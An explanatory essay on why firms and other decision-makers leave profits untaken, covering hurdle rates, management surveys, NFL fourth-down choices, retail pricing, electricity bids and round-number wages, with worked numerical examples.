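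Firms in trouble may also be searching for something researchers don't measure. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* found that firms spent more on R&D the better they performed relative to their peers, the opposite of what we would expect if poor results led to more research. It concludes that firms doing badly tend to cut costs. That makes sense if managers want a quick and certain gain. Cutting $100,000 from a research budget adds $100,000 to this year's profit before tax, while a new product might earn something in five years or nothing at all.

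*Where to Search?* (2018) makes the more basic criticism that most of this research uses goals too broad to predict where a firm will look. A fall in company-wide profit, for example, gives a firm no particular reason to expand a factory rather than revise prices. The evidence that missed targets often lead firms to search is fairly good, but it gives little idea of how large a gain a satisfied firm will leave untaken.

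### When someone would rather not

Agency problems are another explanation, and they can arise even when a manager owns part of the firm. Suppose a manager owns 2% of a company that earns $1,000,000 a year, and could save it $10,000 by closing a branch that a friend runs. Profit would rise by 1%, but the manager's share of the gain would be $200. If the manager would pay $500 to avoid telling the friend, the branch stays open. The other owners would gain $9,800 from closing it, but if an audit to uncover the waste costs $15,000, they might reasonably not order one. Leibenstein would have called this waste X-inefficiency, but George Stigler objected that people in such cases are still maximizing something other than profit.

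Agency problems and aspiration levels can work together. *Unfinished business* (2023), a review of 205 studies, found that decision-makers' experience and expertise influenced how firms responded when performance was below aspirations, while pay and incentives mattered when it was above them. Perhaps everyone has a reason to act when the firm misses its target, but once the firm meets it, managers go further only if they gain from doing so. Incentives may also affect the targets. Keum used managers' annual forecasts as a measure of their targets and found that the consequences of missing a target influenced how ambitious it was.

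The economist Robin Hanson's *Firm Inefficiency* lists 22 apparent inefficiencies, such as keeping employees who everyone knows do little work and almost never recording whose predictions came true. Hanson's working hypothesis is that the people closest to each practice tend to gain from it, and that competition between coalitions is often much fiercer than competition between firms. The examples are not measurements, and Hanson admits that each has some explanation on which it is not really inefficient.

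Some theories on the list describe cases between failing to see a gain and declining it. In a firm that punishes people for bringing bad news, a clerk may know that the company overpays for paper but prefer not to mention it, so the directors don't find out and the firm misses the gain. A firm with a hurdle rate, by contrast, openly rejects every project with an expected return below a set level.

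Telling a firm about a gain, as in the trial with the battery price, would help distinguish these theories. Suppose a consultant shows a company's directors a cheaper supplier of equal quality. If they had never looked because purchasing had no problems, they should switch, and a satisficer might switch too, since the consultant has done the searching. If they already knew about the supplier and thought the change would cost more than it saved, they have no new reason to switch. If the purchasing manager knew but liked the present supplier, telling the manager would change nothing, so the consultant would have to tell the directors.

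## What managers report in surveys

Consultants can only tell a firm about gains they have already found. Asking managers how they decide is cheaper. Economists began doing this in the 1930s, and the answers started a dispute that lasted until the mid-1950s.

### Markups, wages and the overtaking driver

In theory, a firm that maximizes profit expands output until one more unit adds as much to its costs (marginal cost) as to its revenue (marginal revenue). In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch questioned 38 firms about their prices. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997) recounts that a high proportion estimated their average cost at a normal level of output and added a percentage to it. Hall and Hitch thought this rule could maximize profit only by accident. *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013) quotes their report that many managers, perhaps most, made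 no effort to estimate marginal cost or how strongly customers respond to price. Most of those who did thought the estimates had little to do with pricing.

But a crude rule can produce the right price. Take again the company that makes its product for $20 and does best by charging $60. A manager there who simply triples the cost is maximizing profit without knowing anything about demand. The best price P satisfies

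(P − MC) / P = 1/e,

where MC is marginal cost and e is the price elasticity of demand. At $60 the elasticity is 1.5, so both sides equal two-thirds. Now suppose demand grows and the company can sell 120 − p units a month. The best price is now $70, which earns $2,500. A manager who still triples the cost earns $2,400, or 4% less. If profit varies by about $80 a month for other reasons, as before, the manager would need to try each price for about five months to be fairly sure of the difference.

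The key question is therefore whether the markup changes when demand does. Richard Heflebower told a conference in 1953 that firms' margins did rise and fall roughly with the business cycle, and most American economists concluded from this that firms maximize profit. Mongin finds this surprising because Heflebower had not tested, even roughly, whether margins changed by the amount the formula requires.

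In 1946, Richard Lester pointed out that employment in some industries had grown more in the American South than in the North after a minimum wage raised the South's relative labor costs around 1940. He also asked companies how they responded when their relative costs rose. They most often said they made production more efficient. The next most common answers were labor-saving equipment, more sales effort, and changes in price or quality, in that order. Cutting output and jobs came last. Lester inferred that the firms had been missing profits before their costs rose. If so, they had some X-inefficiency and started looking for savings only when they had a problem, much as Cyert and March later described. The ranking doesn't show how much they saved, though.

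Fritz Machlup replied that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers. He also argued, as Friedman later did with his example of a billiard player, that managers need not do the calculations in an economist's model. In *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) recalls his best-known example, a driver who overtakes a truck by judging the situation, without calculating the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them.

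Machlup admitted that this defense covers only part of what people want from a theory of the firm. A similar theory of driving could predict that fog will slow traffic on a busy road, but not how fast any one driver will go. Likewise, the theory of the firm predicts how a wage increase will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what a particular company will charge. Whether an agent takes small gains is a question about individual behavior, so Machlup's argument gives little reason to expect that a particular agent will take them. He called the dispute a draw, since textbooks still taught profit maximization and journals still published alternatives to it.

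Surveys like these are good evidence of how decisions are made but weak evidence of how much profit managers miss. They are more useful when managers state a numerical rule, because one can compare the number with the theoretical optimum.

### Hurdle rates

The clearest rule of this kind is the hurdle rate, the return below which a firm rejects a project. In textbooks it should equal the firm's cost of capital, which is the return its investors could get elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose a project costs $100 now and returns $112 in a year. If the cost of capital is 8%, the project's value today, after subtracting its cost, is

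112/1.08 − 100 = $3.70.

A firm with a 15% hurdle rate turns the project down because it returns only 12%, even though accepting it would make the owners $3.70 richer.

Under this rule, a firm rejects gains that are small relative to the money invested, even if they are large relative to its profit. It would reject a $1 billion version of the project, worth $37 million, but accept a project that turned $1,000 into $1,200, worth $111.

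Managers sometimes state their hurdle rates on conference calls with analysts and investors. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected these statements with a team that read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while firms put their cost of capital at 8.4% on average. The software company Intuit, for example, told analysts in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9 or 9.5% and its hurdle rate was 15%.

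More than half of this gap comes from the way firms count costs. Many leave some head-office expenses out of a project's expected returns and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. If the $100 project also takes $4 of uncharged head-office work, its true return is 8% and it is worth nothing to the owners. In the 15% of cases where Gormsen and Huber could be certain that firms had counted all overhead, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, which is low enough for a firm to accept the $100 project.

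The remaining gap of about three points can still be expensive. Suppose a company has $10 million of possible projects for each percentage point of return above its 8% cost of capital. With an 11% hurdle rate, it passes up $30 million of projects that would have earned its owners an average of 1.5 points above the cost of capital, or $450,000 a year. Halving the gap would cut the loss to a quarter, so this is another second-order loss. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, report that the average gap at US firms grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 points in 2020. In the example, that would nearly triple the owners' loss, to $1.25 million a year.

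Managers know that their hurdle rates exceed their cost of capital. About 65% of firms changed their estimate of their cost of capital within one or two years, but only about 15% changed their hurdle rate. In 2015 the finance chief of Ball Corporation told analysts that its hurdle rate had long been 9%, although its cost of capital was now below 6%. Gormsen and Huber found that when the gap between the two rates widened by one percentage point, a firm's investment rate was 0.8 points lower over the following year. Head office never hears about many of the profitable projects that such firms forgo, because a division manager who knows the hurdle rate is 9% has little reason to propose a project that returns 8%.

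Some firms also misjudge the cost of capital itself, which is closer to failing to notice a gain. Using a standard model of how capital is spread across firms, Gormsen and Huber estimate that these errors lower economy-wide productivity by 5%.

### Good and bad reasons for a high hurdle

A firm that maximizes profit might still turn down the $100 project, because waiting can be worth more than investing now. Suppose the project will return either $132 or $92, with equal chances, and the firm will learn which if it waits a year. It would then invest only if the return were $132. That gives it a 50% chance of having a project worth 132/1.08 − 100 = $22.22 a year from now, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 22.22/1.08 = $10.29 today, compared with $3.70 for investing at once. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* found that measures of what firms gain by waiting explained 35% of the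 variation in their hurdle rates, compared with 10% for the standard model of risk.

Managers' time is also scarce. If a team can supervise only ten projects, taking on one that returns 12% may mean giving up one that returns 20%. This fits the finding that the gap is wider at firms with organizational constraints. Money can be scarce too. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan said it used a 15% hurdle rate because it wanted to pay for investments and dividends out of its own cash flow, but that doesn't explain why it would not borrow for a project that earned more than the cost of the loan.

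A high hurdle rate can also correct for optimistic forecasts. If managers' forecasts run 5% too high, a project forecast to return $112 should be expected to return about $106.67, which is less than the $108 needed to cover the cost of capital.

Among firms that explained on a call why their rate was high or had not fallen, 59% said this created value for investors, which was the most common reason given. Taken literally, that is wrong, because rejecting a project worth $3.70 leaves investors $3.70 poorer. It makes more sense if a high rate restrains managers who would otherwise expand the company for their own benefit, which is an agency problem.

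None of these reasons easily explains why a hurdle rate stays at 9% while the cost of capital falls. Gormsen and Huber also found that firms with more market power had wider gaps between the two and had let them grow, while the gaps at firms with little market power had not grown much. So part of the gap seems to be a mistake, or at least a habit, that firms keep when they face little competition.

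### Earnings per share

Managers may also be optimizing carefully for the wrong target. In a 2025 paper, Itzhak Ben-David and Alex Chinco point out that many managers of large public companies say they maximize earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. The two economists accept this answer and argue that the goal explains a wide range of decisions about borrowing, share issues and acquisitions.

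Earnings per share can rise without making shareholders richer. Suppose a company earns $10 million and has a million shares that sell for $200 each, so it earns $10 a share. It borrows $20 million at 4% interest and buys back 100,000 shares. Ignoring taxes, profit falls to $9.2 million, but earnings per share rise to $10.22. The debt also makes the remaining shares riskier, and in the simplest textbook model this added risk offsets the higher earnings per share, so the shareholders gain nothing.

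A manager who makes this trade acts on a fairly small margin, a 2.2% increase that anyone can calculate from the share price and the interest rate. The same manager might reject a valuable project because its profits would come too late to raise next year's earnings. The owners would then lose the project's whole value, even though the manager optimized well for the chosen target.

### Do managers know how well they are doing?

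The World Management Survey, which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen started in the early 2000s, measures how well firms are run through telephone interviews with plant managers. Interviewers ask open questions about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracks its output and deals with people who perform badly. They score each answer from 1 to 5 without the managers' knowledge and without knowing the firm's financial results.

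Firms' average scores ranged from below 2 to above 4, and firms with higher scores tended to be more productive. This is only a correlation, and experiments that change management practices are a better test of cause. At the end of the interview, managers rated their own firm from 1 to 10. They typically answered about 7, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the firm's productivity. A manager who wrongly believes that the firm is well run has no reason to look for better methods, even if the gain would be large.

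Finance chiefs at larger companies also seem to rely on rules of thumb. Giustinelli and Rossi (2025), in *The Coherence Side of Rationality*, compared their forecasts with five rules from a finance textbook, and over 80% closely matched one of them. Of these, 41% matched a rule on which every cost and investment grows by the same percentage as sales. The rule is usually wrong for equipment, because firms also have to replace what wears out. Firms whose forecasts matched this rule, or an even simpler one that projects each item's past growth, had lower returns on assets than firms whose forecasts took more of the connections between these items into account. The match does not prove that the finance chiefs used the rules, and other differences between the firms could explain some of the gap in returns.

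In most surveys, respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, so Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, paid for accuracy. Over five years they asked 6,594 US businesses, all customers of one payments company, to forecast their sales through that company for the next three months. A forecast within 10% of the true figure won a prize, initially $25.

Only 18% of the 18,060 sales forecasts won, although the owners Bloom and colleagues asked put their chance of winning at 63% on average. The forecasts were about 16% too high on average. Firms would have won about two percentage points more often by forecasting the same sales as in the previous quarter.

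The study included four randomized trials. In the first, half the respondents had to open a free online dashboard showing their recent sales before they made a forecast. This added about 45 seconds and raised the share of winning forecasts by 2 percentage points, from 17.2%. With an average prize of $83, the gain was about $1.66 per forecast. Bloom and colleagues assume that finding the sales figure took 20 of the 45 seconds, which makes the return about $300 an hour. Over all 45 seconds, the return is still more than $130 an hour.

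The second trial varied the prize from nothing to $400. Owners offered $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the forecast, while those offered nothing spent 50. The largest prizes removed about three-quarters of the average optimism, but each extra $100 raised the share of winning forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the error came from biases particular to each firm and from noise, which the extra effort did little to reduce. The other two trials, which gave owners practice at forecasting or had them think through different scenarios first, had no measurable effect.

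None of the four led to better forecasts in the next round. Owners who had used the dashboard may never have learned that it helped, because someone who makes two forecasts a year can hardly tell a 17% chance of winning from a 19% chance. It is also unclear how much profit better forecasts would bring. Firms with more accurate forecasts were larger and grew faster, but success may also make sales easier to predict, and optimism may help some owners motivate themselves and their staff. An agency problem probably does not explain the missed $1.66, since about 94% of the responses came from a founder or chief executive.

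## Decisions that can be checked against a calculated optimum

A firm's decision is harder to check than its sales forecast, because nobody sees what the rejected options would have earned. A researcher has to estimate those payoffs from records, usually of occasions when someone chose the other option, and then compare the best one with what the firm chose. Misoptimization means choosing an option when a measurable alternative would have served the firm's own goal better.

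Suppose the shop had mistakenly charged five cents too much for batteries for a month. The till records might show that battery sales did not fall, and a researcher could conclude that the usual price was too low. But if a few regular customers noticed and began buying their groceries elsewhere, the battery records would not show it, and the researcher would overestimate the gain from charging more.

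The main weakness of this method is that the researcher may miss a cost, and another is that chance can affect the results. If a researcher estimates the profit at 20 different prices from noisy data, the price that looks best will often be one that was charged in a month when profit happened to be high. Both errors make firms look worse at optimizing than they are. The evidence is therefore strongest when there are few plausible hidden costs, or when firms later switch to the option the researcher calculated to be better.

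### Kicking on fourth down

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) looked for a decision with few hidden drawbacks and found one in the National Football League (NFL), American football's top league. A team with the ball gets four attempts, or downs, to move it ten yards. On fourth down it can kick, either to send the ball far from its own goal line (a punt) or to score three points (a field goal). It can also "go for it" with an ordinary play, keeping the ball if it gains the remaining yards and otherwise giving it to the opponent where the play ended.

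This choice probably has little effect on a team's profit except through its chance of winning. Coaches also had strong reasons to get it right, since they earned about $3 million a year on average and more than a fifth of the jobs changed hands each year. The choice comes up often, and every coach can see what the others do.

Romer used play-by-play records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000. He kept to the first quarter, when a team can reasonably try to score as many points as possible relative to its opponent without worrying about the clock. To compare the options he needed to know what it is worth to have the ball at each place on the field, and he found this with dynamic programming, which values each situation by what tends to come next. Let V be the average number of points by which a team in some situation will outscore an equally good opponent from then on. Then

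V = average of (P + B × V_next),

where P is the points the team scores, minus any its opponent scores, before the next situation. B is 1 if the team still has the ball then and −1 if the opponent has it. Each value depends on the others, so Romer estimated the values of 101 situations together.

Having the ball on one's own 1-yard line turned out to be worth −1.6 points, and having it on the opponent's 1-yard line 5.55 points. A touchdown was worth 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4. These values are a little lower than the points scored because the scoring team then has to kick the ball to its opponent.

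The clearest mistake was on the opponent's 2-yard line. A team that goes for it there scores a touchdown about 45% of the time. If it fails, the opponent has the ball right in front of its own goal line, which is still worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth

0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points,

compared with 2.4 for a field goal. Each extra point early in a game adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the field goal gives up about 3 percentage points. Teams in this position early in the game kicked all nine times.

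Teams went for it in only 9 of the 1,604 cases where kicking was better on average, but they kicked in 959 of the 1,068 cases where going for it was better. Those 959 kicks lost an average of 0.35 points each. Romer estimated that better decisions would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points if it changed only its first-quarter choices, and by roughly 2.1 percentage points if it changed them over the whole game. The larger gain is slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. An average team then won eight of its 16 games a year, so it would have won about 4% more.

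A coach could hardly have learned this from his own results. Luck alone typically moves a 16-game record up or down by about two wins. By the test used earlier for a company's prices, he would have needed about 280 seasons of each approach to see the difference. *Fourth Down Decisions* (2021) found that teams that followed two well-known simple models more closely over 19 seasons did only slightly better. But the league's records contain thousands of plays from all over the field, and Romer's calculation needed only the average result of each kind of play, so anyone with the records and some knowledge of statistics could have done it.

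### Could the coaches have been right?

Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances from third-down plays. He then tested reasons a coach might give for not going for it. One is that the coach might know his team was unlikely to succeed that day. If coaches went for it only when their chances were unusually good, those attempts should have gone better than the third-down plays predicted, but the results of 1,338 actual attempts were almost the same as predicted. Another is that failure might discourage the players, but teams did about as well as usual after 636 very bad plays.

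Caution about points does not explain the kicks either. A losing team should take more risks, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. Romer counted 1,147 fourth downs later in the game where his first-quarter figures favored going for it and the team was at least four points behind, but not hopelessly so. Teams went for it on 596 of them.

Coaches may have disliked seeing their chance of winning fall. A team that needs one yard and is between its opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines has a 51% chance of winning if it punts. Going for it raises this to 57% if it works, which it does 64% of the time, and lowers it to 47% if it fails, for an average of a little over 53%. To be indifferent between the two, a coach would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise. Romer could not tell whether coaches had such preferences or were making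 a mistake. He noted that coaches' later decisions would help to show which it was, because better data and more computing power should gradually correct a mistake but would not change what coaches want.

Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, argued that Romer might be wrong about the payoffs because he estimated them from third-down plays. On third down, the defense has to worry about a long pass. On fourth down, a long gain is worth less compared with a short one that keeps the ball, so the defense can concentrate on stopping the short one. Third-down plays might therefore overstate the chance of success on fourth down.

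Adams estimated the chance of success in three other ways. Actual fourth-down attempts, adjusted for when teams choose to make them, gave results within about two percentage points of Romer's. In 535 plays simulated in the video game *Madden NFL 07*, success rates were up to eight percentage points lower than Romer's, a gap that could have been chance. Only a game-theory model, in which both sides choose between a pass and a run, gave a very different answer. In this model, a team with three yards to go on its own 25-yard line succeeds only about a quarter of the time and is right to punt.

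But the model is a weak defense of the coaches. It assumes that every successful pass gains 15 yards and that a team has no chance of success behind its own 20-yard line. Even in this model, teams should have gone for it more often near midfield and close to the opponent's goal line.

A simpler problem, rounding in the data, mattered more. The league's records round the distance a team needs to a whole number of yards, but a coach can see whether it is three inches or a full yard. *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (2019) used exact distances. Teams with only inches to go succeeded about 79% of the time, while those at the long end of "one yard" succeeded about 55% of the time. Among short fourth downs on which teams kicked, the estimated gain from going for it fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percentage points per play with exact distances. Rounding therefore accounted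 for about 40% of the coaches' apparent mistake.

*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier estimate that cautious choices reduce a team's wins by about 0.4 a year. Lowering that estimate by 40% would leave about a quarter of a win.

Analysts can also be too sure of the optimum. For one fourth down in 2023, a popular model estimated that going for it gave a chance of winning 3.6 percentage points higher than kicking a field goal. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, built a similar model and estimated a difference of 1.1 percentage points. They then refitted it to 101 resampled versions of the league's history, and the field goal was the better choice in 44% of the refitted models.

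Brill and colleagues estimated the best choice for every fourth down from 2018 to 2022 and found a clear answer in only 48% of cases. In 44% of all cases, the best choice had an estimated lead of under one percentage point, and most of those were too uncertain to call. A coach's decision in one of these uncertain cases is not clearly a failure to optimize, because even a statistician with 16 years of game data cannot tell which choice was right. Among the clear cases, coaches were right 91% of the time when they should have kicked but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it, a larger difference than random errors would produce.

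### What changed

For more than a decade after a first version of the paper became public (Romer 2002), coaches showed little sign of going for it more often on fourth down. Scientific American reported that the frequency of attempts held fairly steady from 2002 to 2006, and Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) counts 456 attempts in 2004 and 451 in 2014. The number then rose to 766 in 2024. With a week of the 2025 season left, teams had already made 837 attempts, the most in any season, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*.

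The change was also quite sudden. On fourth down with one yard to go, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and still less than half the time in 2017. NBC Sports' *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) reported a rate of 69% early in the 2020 season, and the rate was 71% in 2024.

Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* reports that most coaches knew of Romer's work, and that Bill Belichick, then one of the most successful, admitted reading the paper. It quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who thought that breaking with convention might be excellent strategy but was "a risky career move". People may blame the players when a coach punts and loses, but they blame the coach when he goes for it and fails. This would be an agency problem, because the owner would want the extra quarter of a win, while the coach might reasonably not want to risk a $3 million job for it.

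Fox Sports dates the change to 2017, when bold fourth-down decisions helped Philadelphia win the championship. Other teams may have copied the winner, as Alchian would have expected. But Philadelphia's win would also have made going for it safer for a coach's career, since he could now point to a champion that had done it. The number of attempts cannot show whether coaches changed their minds about which decisions win games or about which would get them fired. Romer's test is therefore less decisive than he hoped, although it does count against a fixed dislike of risk.

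Teams have also become more successful when they go for it on fourth down, converting 57% of attempts in 2024, up from 46% in 2014. But with one yard to go, they already succeeded 65% of the time in 2014 and still tried less than half the time, so better offenses do not explain why they had held back. Rule changes have reduced punting too, partly by letting teams start drives closer to the opponent's end zone.

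The later results are also some evidence against Adams's model, in which going for it on fourth down deep in one's own half nearly always fails. Before the fourth quarter, teams went for it behind their own 40-yard line 9 times in 1994 and 67 times in 2024, and the overall success rate rose. Teams still choose when to go for it, so this is not a clean test of the model.

Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches grew bolder from 2014 to 2022 but generally remained more cautious than a model that maximizes the chance of winning. One exception was that coaches took about as many risks as the model when they were in the opponent's half and had less than a 5% chance of winning. This resembles the behavior of a firm that looks for improvements only after missing its target.

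Going for it more often on fourth down is not always better. *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, by the football statistics company PFF, compares teams' choices with PFF's own model. From 2021 to 2025, the share of calls that matched the model ranged from 72% for Dallas to 81% for Buffalo. Seattle went for it less than any other team but had the second-highest share. Chicago was among the teams that went for it most and had one of the lowest shares. Chicago's coach apparently still favors going for it. Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*, compares him with Detroit's Dan Campbell, who had just gone for it on his own 24-yard line.

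### One price for every store

A football team makes about one clear mistake of this kind per game, while a supermarket chain sets thousands of prices that customers respond to every day. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores. Customers' incomes and sensitivity to price differ a lot between stores, so a chain that maximized profit would charge more in some stores than in others.

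Suppose a chain pays $3 for a product and sells it in two stores. In one, a 1% higher price cuts sales by 2%, and in the other by 3%. By the markup formula given earlier, the best prices are $6.00 and $4.50. If each store would sell 100 units at $5.00, that is the best single price, and the chain earns $400 by charging it. With separate prices, the chain would earn about $414, or 3.5% more.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how shoppers in each store responded to prices and calculated that the median chain gives up $16 million in profit a year. A 2017 version of the paper put the loss at about 7% of profit. The money would go to the chain's owners, and the chain's sales records contain most of the data it would need to find better prices.

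Price differences between chains, by contrast, were roughly what the same calculation predicts. A chain whose customers care less about price charges more on average. So chains seem to get the general level of their prices about right without adjusting them for differences between their stores.

Of the explanations the two economists discuss, people in the industry most often mentioned managers' inertia and concern for the brand. Damage to the brand could be a cost that the calculation leaves out, since customers who find the same cereal for a dollar less across town may stop trusting the chain. If that costs more than $16 million a year, uniform prices maximize profit. Inertia is harder to defend, because a chain could hire a large pricing department for $16 million, so the gain is not small compared with the cost of acting on it. It may still look small to a manager who has always set one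 price and whose pay would hardly change.

### Prices that end in 99

Chains do pay attention to one very small detail of their prices, which is that $4.99 sells much better than $5.00. Many shoppers give too much weight to the digits on the left. A simple model of this is

perceived price = (1 − θ) × price + θ × whole dollars,

where θ measures how far shoppers ignore the cents. If θ is 0.2, a shopper treats $4.99 like $4.79 but $5.00 like $5.00, so adding one cent feels like adding 21. With demand like this, profit drops as soon as the price reaches the next dollar, so the loss from being a cent too high is not second-order.

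In *More Than a Penny's Worth*, Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023) studied 3,500 products at 25 American chains and estimated that shoppers respond to the one-cent difference between a price ending in 99 and the next whole dollar as if it were more than 20 cents. A price of $5.05 therefore makes little sense, because shoppers would see $4.99 as about 25 cents cheaper. All the chains used prices ending in 99, but less often than they should have. Strulov-Shlain estimated that this lost them 1–4% of gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods).

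The chains might have had reasons for this that he couldn't see. He used a change in Israeli law to test how well firms understood their own prices. *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a brief from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, summarizes the study. From January 2014, Israeli supermarkets had to round every price to the nearest 10 agorot, a tenth of a shekel. Until then, about 45% of prices had ended in 99 and almost none in 00. A store that charged 4.99 shekels now had to choose another price, most obviously 4.90 or 5.00.

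About 40% of prices ended in 90 after the change, but 20% ended in 00. Sales of a product that moved from 4.99 to 5.00 were 5–9% lower than if it had moved to 4.90. If the product costs the store 3.00 shekels and 100 people buy it at 4.90, the store earns 190 shekels. If 7% fewer buy it at 5.00, the store earns 186, about 2% less. If the product costs 3.50, the two prices earn almost the same (140 and 139.50), so a store would have trouble noticing the mistake on goods with a low margin.

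Menu costs cannot explain the choice of 5.00, because the law required the store to print a new label anyway. Stores corrected most of the error within a year, as the share of prices ending in 00 fell to 5–8%, and by 2018–19 it was about 3%. Some chains switched abruptly, as if someone at head office had understood the problem. Products that had moved from 00 to 90 were 15 times more likely to stay at 90 than to go back.

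Strulov-Shlain estimates that mispricing initially cost the firms about 0.75 percentage points of profit. They recovered this within about a year and ended up with better prices than before the reform. He argues that they mispriced because they had experimented too little. They had charged 4.99 for years and knew it worked, but since almost no price ended in 00, they could not easily learn what crossing to the next shekel would cost. They could have found out at any time by trying different endings in a few stores.

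The initial mistakes fit Winter's theory of fixed rules. But the firms learned, with no sign that selection had to remove the slow ones first. Taking a year to find a price is slow, but the football league took much longer to learn.

### Electricity bids and payoff size

If firms miss gains because finding them takes effort, those with more to gain should miss fewer. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008) tested this on the Texas electricity market in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*. For each hour, every power company told the grid operator how much extra electricity it would supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller could see these bids and knew roughly what it cost to run each power plant, so they could calculate which bids would have been most profitable for each company.

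Suppose a company has already promised 1,000 megawatt-hours at a fixed price and is deciding how to bid for more. A higher market price earns it nothing on the promised electricity, so only the extra sales count. The best markup over the cost of its last unit is

price − cost = extra sales / sales lost per dollar of price.

If an electricity seller will sell an extra 100 megawatt-hours, and each dollar added to its price would reduce its sales by 20 megawatt-hours, it should charge $5 above cost.

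The companies with the most at stake bid close to this optimum. Smaller companies asked for prices that rose far too steeply with quantity, so they sold little even when the market price was well above their costs. They gave up profit that would have gone to them as the sellers.

As with the shop's price trial, the gain has to cover the work of getting it. A trading desk that costs $500,000 a year pays off for a company that could earn an extra $1,000 an hour ($8.76 million a year), but not for one that could earn an extra $50 an hour ($438,000 a year). The small company would then maximize profit by bidding badly. But large companies also trade more often and can hire more skilled people, so the study does not show that higher stakes alone would have made the small ones bid well.

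### Round-number wages

Firms also set wages, and far more jobs pay exactly $10.00 an hour than $9.90 or $10.10. Employers might choose round numbers because workers like them, just as shoppers like prices ending in 99. Arindrajit Dube, Alan Manning and Suresh Naidu (2018) tested this in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-Optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*. They randomly varied the pay they offered for the same task on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The share of people who accepted did not jump at a round number. So employers seem to gain nothing from rounding, and could have learned this by varying their own offers.

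How much employers lose by rounding depends on how easily workers leave. Suppose a worker produces $14.70 an hour, and a 1% higher wage brings the employer 2% more workers. The most profitable wage is then $9.80. An employer that rounds up to $10.00 pays 2% more per worker but also attracts more workers, so its profit falls by only about 0.13%. This is a second-order loss, like that from a slightly wrong price. If the employer could instead hire as many workers as it wanted at $9.80, the extra 20 cents would be wasted, and could put a firm with a thin profit margin out of business. Rounding can be common only if most employers have some power over wages, which is the "monopsony" in the paper's title.

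Germán Reyes (2026), in *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms*, found the same clustering in records of over 200 million new hires in Brazil. Firms that often hired at round salaries were less sophisticated and did worse in their markets. This is consistent with managers rounding to avoid working out an exact wage. But rounding may not be why these firms did worse, since a loss of 0.13% would hardly affect their performance, and a firm that rounds wages probably takes other shortcuts too.

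The size of the gain alone does not predict which mistakes last. Retail chains forgo millions of dollars, yet once Israeli supermarkets had both kinds of price on their shelves, they corrected an error worth less than 1% of profit within about a year.

| Decision | Gain missed | Stakes for the decision-maker | Quality of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking on fourth down | About one win every three seasons in Romer's estimate; later corrections make it smaller | A job worth about $3 million a year, which a conspicuous failure could endanger | Poor from one team's results, good from the whole league's records |
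| One price in all of a chain's stores | $16 million a year for the median chain | Large for the owners, probably small for the manager who sets prices | Good sales records, but few deliberate differences between stores |
| Too few prices ending in 99 | 1–4% of gross profit | A small amount per sale on thousands of products | Good if the chain tries different endings |
| Prices ending in 00 after the Israeli reform | About 0.75 percentage points of profit at first | A small amount per sale on many products | Good once both 90 and 00 endings were in use |
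| Electricity bids in Texas | Little for large sellers, much more of the available profit for small ones | High for large sellers, low for small ones | Frequent, but hard to interpret without skilled staff |
| Round-number wages | About 0.13% of profit in the worked example | A few cents an hour per worker | Poor unless the employer varies its offers |

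## Productivity gaps and changes in competition

Comparing a firm's decisions with a calculated optimum tests only one kind of decision at a time. To estimate how much of the available gains a whole firm misses, economists can compare it with similar firms, or with itself before and after a new rival forced it to change.

### Cheap improvements that nobody had made

Economists who measured inefficiency in the 1950s and early 1960s mostly measured the harm from wrong prices. Leibenstein's *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* collected their estimates, which were tiny. One put the cost of monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national income, and most estimates of the harm from tariffs were well below 1%.

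This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If monopolies charge a fraction g more than the competitive price, and e is the price elasticity of demand, the loss to society as a share of national income is about

½ × e × g² × (monopolies' share of national output).

Leibenstein calculated that if monopolies made up half the economy and set prices 20% too high, with an elasticity of 1.5, the loss would be 1.5%. With prices 8% too high, which he thought more realistic, the loss would be only 0.24%. It falls this quickly because it is second-order, meaning it varies with the square of the price gap, like a firm's loss from setting its own price slightly wrong.

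The loss from unnecessary costs is proportional to their size. If firms in a monopolized third of the economy had costs 0.3% higher than necessary, the waste would be 0.1% of national income, more than the estimated loss from monopoly pricing. Leibenstein thought real firms wasted far more than that.

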